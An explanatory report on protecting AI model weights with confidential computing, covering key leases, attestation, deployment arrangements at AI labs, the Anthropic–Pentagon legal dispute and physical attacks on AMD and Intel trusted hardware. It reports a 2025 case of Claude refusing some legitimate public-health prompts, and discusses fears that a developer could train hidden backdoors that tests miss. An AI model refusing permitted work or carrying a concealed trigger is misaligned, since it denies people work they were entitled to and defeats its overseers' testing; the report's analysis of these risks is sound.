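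The length of the lease determines how quickly the owner can stop a copy and how long the copy can run during an outage. Suppose the guest renews every *r* minutes and each renewal lasts *L* minutes. If the guest renews just before the owner disables the key, it can keep running for almost *L* minutes. If the connection fails just before a renewal is due, it can keep running for *L − r* minutes.

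With one-hour leases renewed every ten minutes, every copy stops within an hour of the owner deciding to shut the model down, and the service survives network failures of up to 50 minutes. If leases last a week and are renewed daily, the service can survive six days offline, but the owner may have to wait a week for every copy to stop. The service can only survive outages shorter than the owner's maximum wait, because the guest cannot distinguish a broken cable from one the operator has unplugged.

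Renewing leases takes little computing. A thousand guests that renew every ten minutes send fewer than two requests per second. The larger drawback is that every customer depends on the key service all the time. NVIDIA expects a guest to "fail closed" during a key service outage, meaning that it does not run without its key. An outage affects only the few guests that are starting if the service is needed just at start-up, but with leases a long enough outage stops all guests.

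Many customers run models on their own servers to avoid depending on an outside company. A hospital would worry that a fault at the model owner could disable a tool its doctors use at night, and a site without an internet connection could not renew its lease at all. A lease also lets the model owner shut off the customer's service remotely, which governments that insist on running models inside their own borders may be trying to prevent.

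The guest's software enforces the lease, but the operator may be able to interfere with it. A host can give its guests a false time, so a guest that relies on the host's clock could run for a month on a one-hour lease. The guest could instead count its answers and stop after, say, 10,000 without a renewal. It would keep the count in its private memory, which the host cannot roll back. A restart would erase the count, but the guest would then need the key again.

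An intruder who takes over the guest's operating system could turn off the lease check. Schwarz and Rossow built an inspection agent that runs at a higher privilege level than the guest's operating system, and a lease check could in principle run there too.

The owner also has to choose what the guest does when a lease runs out. The guest can stop answering but keep the weights in memory, so it can recover as soon as the connection returns. Alternatively, it can erase the weights so that a later attack can't take them from memory, but then it has to get the key and load them again. A sensible compromise would be to stop answering immediately and erase the weights if no renewal arrives within a few hours.

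### Repeated attestation

The key service can send a new challenge at each renewal and check the CPU and GPUs again. This lets the owner act on what it has learned since the guest started. For example, firmware that looked safe in March may have a known vulnerability by June. The guest's report would be the same in both months, but in June the key service could refuse to renew the lease until the operator installed the fix.

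Repeated attestation would not expose an intruder who broke into the guest after launch. It would also have little effect without a lease, because the guest would keep the weights even after the owner learned that something was wrong.

Each additional check also depends on more companies. In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, the verifier can pass GPU reports to NVIDIA's attestation service and CPU reports to Intel's. If the verifier has no other way to check the reports, an outage at either company could prevent a renewal. A model owner could check only the lease every few minutes and repeat the full attestation once a day.

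### Who relies on whom in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA offers a reference architecture, a standard design for others to follow, for running proprietary models on customers' own servers. NVIDIA last updated the version for virtual machines in June 2026. It aims to leave the model owner in NVIDIA's words with "exclusive control" of the weights even on a customer's premises. The design sets out what the parties rely on each other for and what each must not get:

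| Party | What the others rely on it for | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Choosing the approved software and protecting the model | Control of the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operating logs |
| Data owner | Deciding which data may enter and what the system may log or keep | Unencrypted weights, keys or the model's internal workings |
| Operator | Availability, and launching and running the platform correctly | Unencrypted weights, keys or the guest's decrypted memory |
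| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Correct protections, measurements and security fixes | The real model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority, which runs the key service | Enforcing the release policy and keeping records | Control of the host or the guest, by default |

NVIDIA adds application developers and end users to this list, and neither group gets the weights or the keys.

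The other parties have no technical way to make the operator keep the model available. The model owner's "exclusive control" is therefore control over who can read the weights, and does not guarantee that the model will run.

Separating the operator from the key-release authority matters most for the weights. If the hospital ran both the server and the key service, its administrators could change the policy and release the key to an ordinary machine. NVIDIA separates the two roles by default, but one organisation could still take on both. The model owner needs to prohibit that in the contract or keep control of the key service.

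In NVIDIA's design, the parties agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, and are not expected to read all of each other's source code. This is more practical than the open source code that Pattern Labs and Anthropic want, since many companies regard the software that serves their models as a trade secret. But NVIDIA says the design does not protect the data owner against a malicious guest image from the model owner or an application that records prompts. A hospital that cannot read the code knows only that the guest runs the program the model owner chose. NVIDIA suggests a source review or an outside audit for especially sensitive uses, and a hospital with patient records would have good reason to ask for one.

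The operator also has to run a service it cannot see inside. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* gives it signals about health, capacity, failures and attestation, but no prompts, answers or weights. The model owner decides which events the guest reports, and the operator decides whether to collect them. If the guest fails for a reason those events don't cover, the operator may have to ask the model owner for help.

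### Testing whether a refusal works

NVIDIA lists nine acceptance tests for a new installation. In several, the testers change the guest's disk image, number of processors or launch policy, switch a GPU out of confidential mode, or let the data needed for attestation expire. The guest should not receive a key in any of these cases. In another test, they send a harmless sample key to an approved guest to check that a correct request succeeds. The testers also try to access the guest through remote login, debugging tools and a memory dump.

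The nine tests are instructions for whoever installs the system, each with the result it should produce. They are not evidence of how well real installations perform. They also omit the harder part of revocation, which is stopping a model that is already running. The test with a disabled key covers only start-up. A model owner that relies on leases would have to add a test that disables the key while the model is running and checks that it stops.

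The same limit applies in an emergency. NVIDIA's emergency measure is to stop releasing keys, even to guests the owner had approved. The measure calls for a documented authority and an audit record. That record matters to customers because one administrator at the key service could prevent every affected server from recovering after its next reboot.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

A model owner with many customers would have to set up these conditions with each of them. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released a developer preview of a proposed common format called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is an open standard that lets a model's builder set the conditions for decrypting the weights on someone else's machines, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The preview includes a specification, a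 Python toolkit and public tests.

The exchange is similar to the one described above, but the builder decides whether the guest also needs a report from the GPU. The main potential advantage over NVIDIA's design is that a builder could express its conditions in the same way for different clouds and customers, if other companies adopt the format.

The builder can withdraw access later if the infrastructure no longer meets the conditions. Before it releases a key, the key service checks certificates, signatures, revocation status and whether the evidence is fresh. These checks can block the next start, but to stop a guest that has already decrypted the weights, the builder would also need a lease or some other mechanism that keeps working after start-up.

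OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps users confirm that nobody secretly added anything to the published version, but it is little evidence that the design is secure.

The public tests are much less demanding than OPAQUE's own runs. Help Net Security found that all 91 checks, on four levels, passed, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The introductory demonstration runs the key service and the guest's logic in one ordinary Python program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The tests therefore show that the code makes the right decision about the evidence it receives, but not that a particular server can produce genuine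 evidence. The missing GPU check is a serious gap for large models, because the decrypted weights spend most of their time on the GPUs.

To use the standard, a company has to repeat the exchange on the machines it plans to rent or sell to. Even then, it cannot tell from a valid signature whether the signature came from the chip or from an attacker who had extracted the chip's signing key.

### Who holds which power

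The table below covers a guest with eight GPUs whose hardware works as designed. The key service runs outside the operator's control, and its administrators may work for the model owner or a separate company. The data owner has none of these powers unless it is also the operator, but it can always stop sending prompts.

| Power | Operator | Model owner | Administrators of the key service |
|---|---|---|---|
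| Read the weights | No | Yes, from its own copy | Yes, if they release the key to an unprotected machine and have a copy of the encrypted weights |
| Change the model | No | Only by supplying a new version for the operator to launch | No, but they could approve an altered guest |
| Start it | Only with the key | Only if the operator launches the guest | They can refuse the key |
| Stop a running copy | Yes, at any time | Only through a lease, or a command that the operator lets through | Only by refusing to renew a lease |
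| Restart it | Only with the key, which the guest has to request again | Only if the operator relaunches the guest | They can refuse the key |
| Move it to another server | Only by starting a new guest that can get the key | It can approve or rule out machines but cannot carry out the move | They can refuse the key to the new guest |
| Revoke permission to run it | No | Yes for future starts, and for running copies only with a lease | Yes, with the same limit |

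## How are frontier models run on other companies' hardware today?

Labs, the companies that develop frontier models, protect their models on other companies' machines with a mix of hardware, software and contracts. A lab may rent a whole cluster of servers, let a cloud company sell its model, or place the model in a customer's own data centre. Confidential hardware is most clearly useful in the customer's data centre, where the lab has the least oversight. In the table, a party "could read" the weights if the hardware doesn't prevent it, even if a contract forbids it.

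| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Who could read the weights | Who can stop the model | What protects the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster rented by a lab, such as Anthropic's at Google | The supplier | The lab, and the supplier unless confidential mode is on | Both | Contract and access controls, plus hardware where confidential mode is on |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Anthropic, from its own copy, and AWS as a company | AWS | Contract, and AWS hardware and software designed to keep out its own staff |
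| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, on Dell servers | The service is managed, in the customer's building | Google | The customer, and Google if it controls the keys | NVIDIA's confidential computing |
| SpaceXAI's models on Dell servers (announced) | The customer | SpaceXAI | The customer, and SpaceXAI if it controls the keys | NVIDIA's confidential computing |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple | Apple | Mainly Apple's own control of the servers, since the design is there to protect users' data |
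| Claude on Pentagon systems | The Pentagon or its contractors | Anthropic, and whoever runs the machines unless the hardware prevents it | The Pentagon | Contract and the security of the host system |

### Clusters that a lab rents

Anthropic has rented large amounts of computing power from suppliers including SpaceX and Google, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Amazon is its main training partner, and the two companies worked together in 2025 on Project Rainier, a cluster of a million chips. Anthropic's deal with Google covers a further 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with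 Google and Broadcom*.

Some of these suppliers also compete with Anthropic. Google develops Gemini, and SpaceX develops Grok. According to Wccftech's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its Mish Mash of GPUs*, SpaceX also rents out space in its Colossus 2 data centre to Google and to Reflection, another model developer. A lab's weights can therefore be stored in a data centre owned by a company that is trying to improve its own models.

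The suppliers also have strong reasons not to steal a tenant's weights. They earn billions from these contracts and would probably lose them, and other customers too, if they did. Amazon and Google would also damage their own investment by stealing Claude. A disclosure in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, lists Google and Amazon Web Services as the only publicly held companies with 10% or more of Anthropic's stock.

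These incentives act on companies, but a thief may be a single employee or an intruder. They are also weaker for a supplier with little reputation to lose. In August 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a six-year agreement with Volta, a cloud company that had only just launched. Anthropic may have inspected Volta's security closely before signing, but Volta had no long track record.

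Hardware could reduce the tenant's reliance on the supplier's honesty, but only on part of this capacity. SpaceX rents NVIDIA GB300 systems to Reflection. These belong to the Blackwell line, which has a confidential mode, but a rental agreement doesn't show whether the tenant turns that mode on. On TPUs and Trainium, the company that vouches for the chip usually also operates it, which is the problem described earlier.

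Security statements from OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 leave open whether their frontier weights run in confidential mode on rented clusters. OpenAI has signed computing deals with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, among others. In its 2024 post on secure infrastructure, it called for accelerators that could prove their identity and for weights that stay encrypted until they reach an authorised GPU. It proposed these as work for the industry and did not say that it protected its own weights this way. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held its weights. Such limits hinder an outside intruder much more than a supplier whose own machines hold the weights.

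Either side can stop a model on a rented cluster. The lab can shut down its own software, and the supplier can cut the power or the network. A contract can make the supplier pay for cutting the lab off without cause, but it can't keep the servers running. A lab with several suppliers can move its users to another cluster if one supplier cuts it off. But the weights are then harder to keep secret, because they are only as safe as they are at the least secure supplier.

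### Models that a cloud company sells

A customer can also buy access to a model from a cloud company. Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, and Google sells it through Vertex AI. The customer uses its existing cloud account, and the cloud company provides the servers. Amazon and Google take a share of the revenue from these sales, according to ITPro. This gives them an interest in keeping the service running.

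A model owner has less control on Bedrock than on a cluster it rents for itself. According to AWS's documentation, the Bedrock team copies each model into accounts that AWS owns and operates. The model's developer has no access to those accounts, so it can't see customers' prompts or the model's answers. This protects the data owner, who may not want Anthropic to read its documents, but it also means Anthropic can't log in to check on its weights or switch off its model. To stop Bedrock from serving Claude, Anthropic would have to ask AWS, and rely on its contract if AWS refused.

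AWS's main technical safeguard against access by its own staff is the Nitro System, the design behind its modern servers. Nitro moves storage, networking and management off the main processor and onto separate cards that AWS designs. A very small hypervisor remains on the main processor, and nobody can log in to it. AWS staff manage the server through a fixed set of authenticated and logged commands, none of which gives them access to a customer's memory. AWS calls this "no operator access" and says it also covers servers with GPUs and Trainium chips.

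AWS's Nitro removes the operator's power to read memory in a different way from AMD's or Intel's protections. A confidential guest's memory on an AMD chip stays encrypted even if the hypervisor is malicious, whereas Nitro relies on the hypervisor being what AWS says it is, with no hidden command for reading memory. An ordinary technician can't read the guest's memory in either case, but with Nitro alone, AWS as a company could in principle write and install different software that reads it.

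In 2023, AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. NCC Group found no gaps in it that would undermine AWS's claims, and AWS has since written the promise into its terms of service. A favourable outside review is better evidence than the company's word, especially when customers can't inspect the system themselves. But the review covered the architecture at one point in time, so customers can't use it to verify what software a particular server is running now. The contract partly makes up for this by giving customers grounds to sue if AWS breaks its promise.

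On Bedrock, Nitro's restrictions protect the weights mostly against individuals, such as a dishonest engineer. AWS itself runs the accounts and the serving software, which has to load the weights to answer requests. So if AWS's management decided to copy Claude, or a government ordered it to, Anthropic's protection would be mainly legal. The same is true of Vertex AI when Google runs Claude on TPUs, because Google then supplies the chip, the servers and the service.

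### Models in the customer's own data centre

Contracts are a weaker safeguard when a lab has hundreds of customers, each with its own server room and administrators. Dell, which has an interest in this market because it sells the servers, told its 2026 conference that 67% of AI workloads in its own survey ran outside the cloud. That figure also includes workloads on devices and in rented space in shared data centres. Until recently, most of the models available to run outside the cloud had weights that anyone could download.

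Google now offers Gemini on other companies' hardware through Google Distributed Cloud, the version of its cloud that runs in other organisations' buildings. NVIDIA announced that Gemini 3.0 was available this way in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential computing protects both the weights and the customer's data. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash and also mentions attestation and a secure BIOS (the software that starts the server) as protections.

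Flash is Google's name for its faster, lighter models. Placing one on customers' premises is a sensible first step, since its theft would hurt Google less than the theft of its largest model. The product is therefore limited evidence of how willing Google would be to place its most valuable weights there.

SpaceXAI plans a similar product. NVIDIA says SpaceXAI will bring its latest models to Dell's servers, where confidential computing will protect the weights and the customer's data "end to end". This product had only been announced, whereas customers could already try Gemini in preview. Both descriptions come from companies selling the equipment, and neither includes a test of how well the protection works.

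The customer may also have a smaller role in running these machines than their location suggests. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes the Google system as fully managed, and says that customers keep complete control over where their data is stored, their network policies and their security protocols. A customer can therefore decide what the system may connect to without maintaining it, and can still unplug the server. Whether Google can stop a running copy depends on the arrangements for its keys.

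Customers who dislike that dependence can instead run models with downloadable weights on the same servers. Dell offers several, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and NVIDIA's Nemotron. These weights don't have to be kept secret, so the customer can inspect, copy, restart and move the model freely, and no key holder can prevent it from starting. A hospital may well accept a somewhat less capable model in exchange for that control.

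### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute to assure users that Apple itself couldn't read their AI requests. The system, which Apple introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple runs the servers and supplies the models, so it had no outside operator to hide the weights from.

A request goes roughly like this:

1. The user's device obtains attestations from a group of servers. It checks that each server is running software that Apple has entered in a public log.
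2. The device encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. An outside company relays the message, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
3. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
4. The server deletes the user's data.

The servers have no remote login that would let Apple's staff look inside while a request is running. Apple also publishes the server software so that outside researchers can check it on behalf of users, most of whom will never read it. This addresses a weakness of attestation noted earlier, that a matching measurement means little to somebody who doesn't know what the measured program does. Apple can't secretly use a different version for one user, because that user's device would detect that the version is missing from the log.

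Apple designed the servers around its own chips, so users still have to trust Apple's hardware. Apple can also stop the service at any time, but users would lose little because they have no weights or long-running work on the servers.

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on users' devices and in Private Cloud Compute. Using an outside model doesn't have to weaken users' protection, because Google can supply the model without seeing their requests. But Google also has an interest in the weights. Private Cloud Compute is designed to keep Apple's staff from accessing users' data, so Google has to rely mainly on its agreement with Apple to control what Apple does with the model. If Apple moved to servers with another company's chips, users would also have to trust that company.

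### A customer that feared the model owner

In all these arrangements, the model owner's main worry is what others might do with its weights. In 2026 the US Defense Department raised the opposite concern, arguing that Anthropic might use its position as the model's developer to interfere with military operations.

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. It got the model through other companies' platforms and accepted a usage policy that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, it asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI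 made possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced soon afterwards that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

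Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, first made the Pentagon's technical case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and said it could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On 17 March, in a declaration to the California court, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during an operation.

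Anthropic replied in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that once Claude was on classified Pentagon systems, it could not access the model, see how anyone used it, disable it or alter it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarized the brief as a claim that there was no "kill switch". Anthropic could influence Claude only before deployment.

### How a new Claude reaches the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the evidence about how deployment worked, most of which the government did not dispute:

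1. Anthropic trains a model and provides it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model's security and its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of people and with expected results.
3. The Pentagon decides whether to approve it. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
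4. The approved model goes into use. It is static, meaning that its weights do not change by themselves, and Anthropic cannot change them remotely.
5. If the Pentagon wants a newer version, Anthropic has to supply another complete model, which goes through the same tests.

This answers Michael's point about drift, at least for a deployed copy. New data can't degrade a model whose weights stay the same. Training on new data might make the next model worse, but the Pentagon could test it before replacing the old one.

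The commercial version of Claude includes software that monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor only gives prompts a risk score. It can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its usage policy, so if the Pentagon had used Claude for something the policy forbade, Anthropic would have had to find out by other means and then rely on the contract.

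Restrictions in a product are another kind of influence, because they can stop legitimate work without anyone sending the model a command. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that anybody at the agency thought Anthropic had caused it deliberately.

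The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. Michael based this on a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's two limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy. A rule that requires a phone call could delay an operation if officers obeyed it, but it gives the company no way to stop a model that is already running.

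The government largely gave up the claim about shutting Claude off. Michael's second declaration, on 24 March, omitted it and covered only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers later told the California court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the department feared Anthropic would supply a new version it had "poisoned". Whitford (2026) reported in *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says* that Anthropic told the Washington court in May that the department had "abandoned" part of its argument.

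The fear of a poisoned update is harder to dismiss, because testing only shows how a model responds to the prompts in the test. A developer with bad intentions could train the model to behave differently in a situation that the testers didn't try. By comparing hashes, the Pentagon could confirm that it was running the weights it had tested, but not that those weights were free of such behavior. The same is true of every other developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

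### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Section 3252, the law in that case, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms was not one. The record gave no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and had acted without giving it a fair chance to respond.

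Lin cited the government's conduct as evidence that it did not believe its own warnings. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security to force it to supply Claude. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. The government was also discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

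The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a different law, Section 4713. That law applies to "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, and it does not require a bad motive. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges found, by two to one, that this wording covers Anthropic's ordinary training of Claude because the training built in restrictions on what the model would do.

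Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security tasks the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as accepting that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions.

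The two rulings therefore agree more about the technology than their results suggest, since neither depends on Anthropic having a hidden way to control the model after delivery. The appeals court was concerned with Anthropic's control before delivery, the only kind of influence Anthropic's brief had acknowledged. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model would still be unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Proof that nobody could reach the deployed model would not have settled either concern.

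Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read together with the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. Otherwise, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. The objection is especially strong for AI because developers commonly train models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, the government could treat that training as a supply-chain risk whenever a refusal hindered its work.

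### What the dispute means for keys

The National Law Review warns that the ruling could reach many ordinary products. A company that can cut off its software when a customer doesn't pay could be said to "deny" the government access, and one that can send out updates could be said to "manipulate" the product. This is a commentator's reading, and the court did not rule on a supplier of that kind.

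The warning matters for any model owner that wants to use key leases. Anthropic could tell the courts that it had no way to shut Claude down because, at the time, a deployed copy didn't need Anthropic's permission to keep running. If the Pentagon's servers had needed to renew a key from Anthropic every hour, that statement would have been false. Even a key needed only at start-up would have let the company prevent a restart. A lease protects a model owner against a customer that misuses the model, but it also gives the owner the kind of outside control over a military customer that the Pentagon said it feared.

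A customer of this kind could ask to hold the keys itself, or to have a third party hold them under rules that the model owner can't change alone. If the customer held the keys, its administrators would have a way to decrypt the weights. Having a third party hold them could protect the weights and still prevent the owner from stopping an operation, provided both sides trusted the third party and could always reach it. But the owner could then enforce limits on use only through its contract, which is roughly the position Anthropic was already in.

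The customer can always stop using the model. On 27 February, the day of Trump's order, the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop using it and told Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months in the meantime. Replacing a model that an organization depends on takes much longer than switching it off, and that dependence gives the supplier some bargaining power even without a technical means of control.

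### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

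The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not ban Anthropic's products across the federal government.

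## Does the protection hold against an operator with physical access?

The protection does not hold against a determined operator on the AMD and Intel server processors that researchers have tested. An operator can open a server and attach equipment to it, and since 2024 researchers have defeated the protections with parts that cost from under $10 to under $1,000. In several cases they obtained attestation keys, the secret keys a chip uses to sign its reports. With an attestation key, an operator could trick a model owner into sending the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected machine.

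### What the chip makers promise

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all exclude advanced physical attacks from their promises, but they draw the line in different places.

AMD promises protection against physical attacks only when the machine is switched off. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* lists protection against "offline" physical attacks such as cold boot, in which an attacker cuts the power and quickly reads what remains in the memory chips. The attacker gets only encrypted data. When researchers reported an attack on a running machine in October 2025, AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that "physical vector attacks are out of scope" and that it planned no fix.

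In a technical paper, Intel (2026) lists what a customer can expect from each of two memory protection modes. The stronger mode stores a short check code with each block of memory.

| Danger | Attack through software, either mode | Physical attack, standard mode | Physical attack, with check codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the data | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Someone alters the data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
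| Someone puts old data back | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

"Partly" in the first row means that the encryption keeps data secret from someone who sees the encrypted bytes only once, but not from someone who can watch them change, as an operator with equipment in a running server can.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope but list protection against basic ones as a goal, and their examples of basic attacks are interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a component and its socket and lets someone record or alter the signals passing through. NVIDIA can meet this goal on PCIe because its own hardware encrypts the traffic there. The DDR memory is attached to the CPU, so NVIDIA relies on AMD's or Intel's encryption to protect it. Neither company promises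 to stop a memory interposer, so a model owner who read only NVIDIA's paper would expect more protection than NVIDIA and the CPU maker together provide.

### How encrypted memory gives away secrets

AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted bytes. Intel's does too, in blocks of 16 bytes. If a block only ever holds a few different values, an observer can gradually build a dictionary that matches each encrypted version to the original value.

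Many programs that use secret keys speed up their calculations with a table of precomputed values, and pieces of the key determine which entries they look up. An observer who recognises those entries can work out the key. AMD's newer chips hide the encrypted bytes from the host's software, but not from equipment attached to the memory itself.

Weights are a poor target for the same method. They stay constant while a model is running, and a 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, so few blocks are likely to repeat. The equipment in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) could also monitor only one memory channel at a time, where a channel is one of the parallel connections between a processor and its memory. Intel's protections require at least 16 channels on the servers tested. Collecting hundreds of gigabytes of weights this way would be slow, but one channel is enough to capture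 a key.

### The attacks since 2024

The table covers four attacks on memory and one on the chip's firmware. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory modules. SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs, matters to confidential guests because Intel's attestation for TDX depends on an SGX enclave.

| Attack | Processors | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | The maker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
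| BadRAM (2024) | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generation | Under $10 | Access to a guest's encrypted memory | Firmware fix |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel Xeon, third generation, with DDR4 | Interposer that only listens | An SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel Xeon, third generation, with DDR4, and AMD chips with SEV-SNP | Interposer for under €50 | Power to read and write SGX memory, and a possible way to read and alter AMD guests | Out of scope |
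| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel Xeon, fourth and fifth generation and Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 | Interposer and second-hand analyser for under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key valid for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD guest | Out of scope |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan, part of the third generation | None | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys | No action |

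BadRAM made a memory module report twice its real size. The processor then used two different addresses for the same place in memory, and the attacker could reach protected data through the unprotected one. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers could tamper with encrypted data, restore old data and manipulate the reverse map table, which normally keeps the hypervisor from overwriting a guest. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains that an administrator with full control of the host's software could carry out the attack without opening the server if the memory modules leave their settings unlocked.

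That may be why AMD fixed this one. Its new firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts, and the attestation report shows whether the check succeeded, so a model owner can refuse to release a key unless it did.

Battering RAM got around that kind of check with an interposer that behaves normally while the machine starts and creates the duplicate addresses later. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the attack, and KU Leuven puts the cost of the device at less than 50 euros. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD accepted that the method could compromise the secrecy and integrity of SEV-SNP guests, and said it would not release a fix.

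WireTap and TEE.fail both recorded encrypted memory and built dictionaries from it. SecurityWeek reported that the WireTap team took an attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. Intel answered that both WireTap and Battering RAM require direct access to the hardware, and that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker who has it. TEE.fail then extended the method to DDR5 memory, and therefore to the processors in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks were out of scope.

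The low cost of TEE.fail matters as much as its result. Earlier research had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost around $170,000, which would have limited such attacks to well-funded laboratories. Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. They still needed full control of the host's software to steer the data they wanted onto the channel they were watching. An operator already has that control, which an outsider would find hard to get.

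### An attestation secret taken by software alone

AMD's chips keep attestation keys inside the security controller, where a memory interposer cannot reach them. TEE.fail therefore obtained keys belonging to a program in an AMD guest, but not AMD's attestation keys. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the root secret used to derive attestation keys on EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP. They needed no physical equipment, because a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code let them run their own firmware on the security controller.

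Anyone who has the root secret can compute the attestation key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet. This defeats the protection against firmware rollback described earlier.

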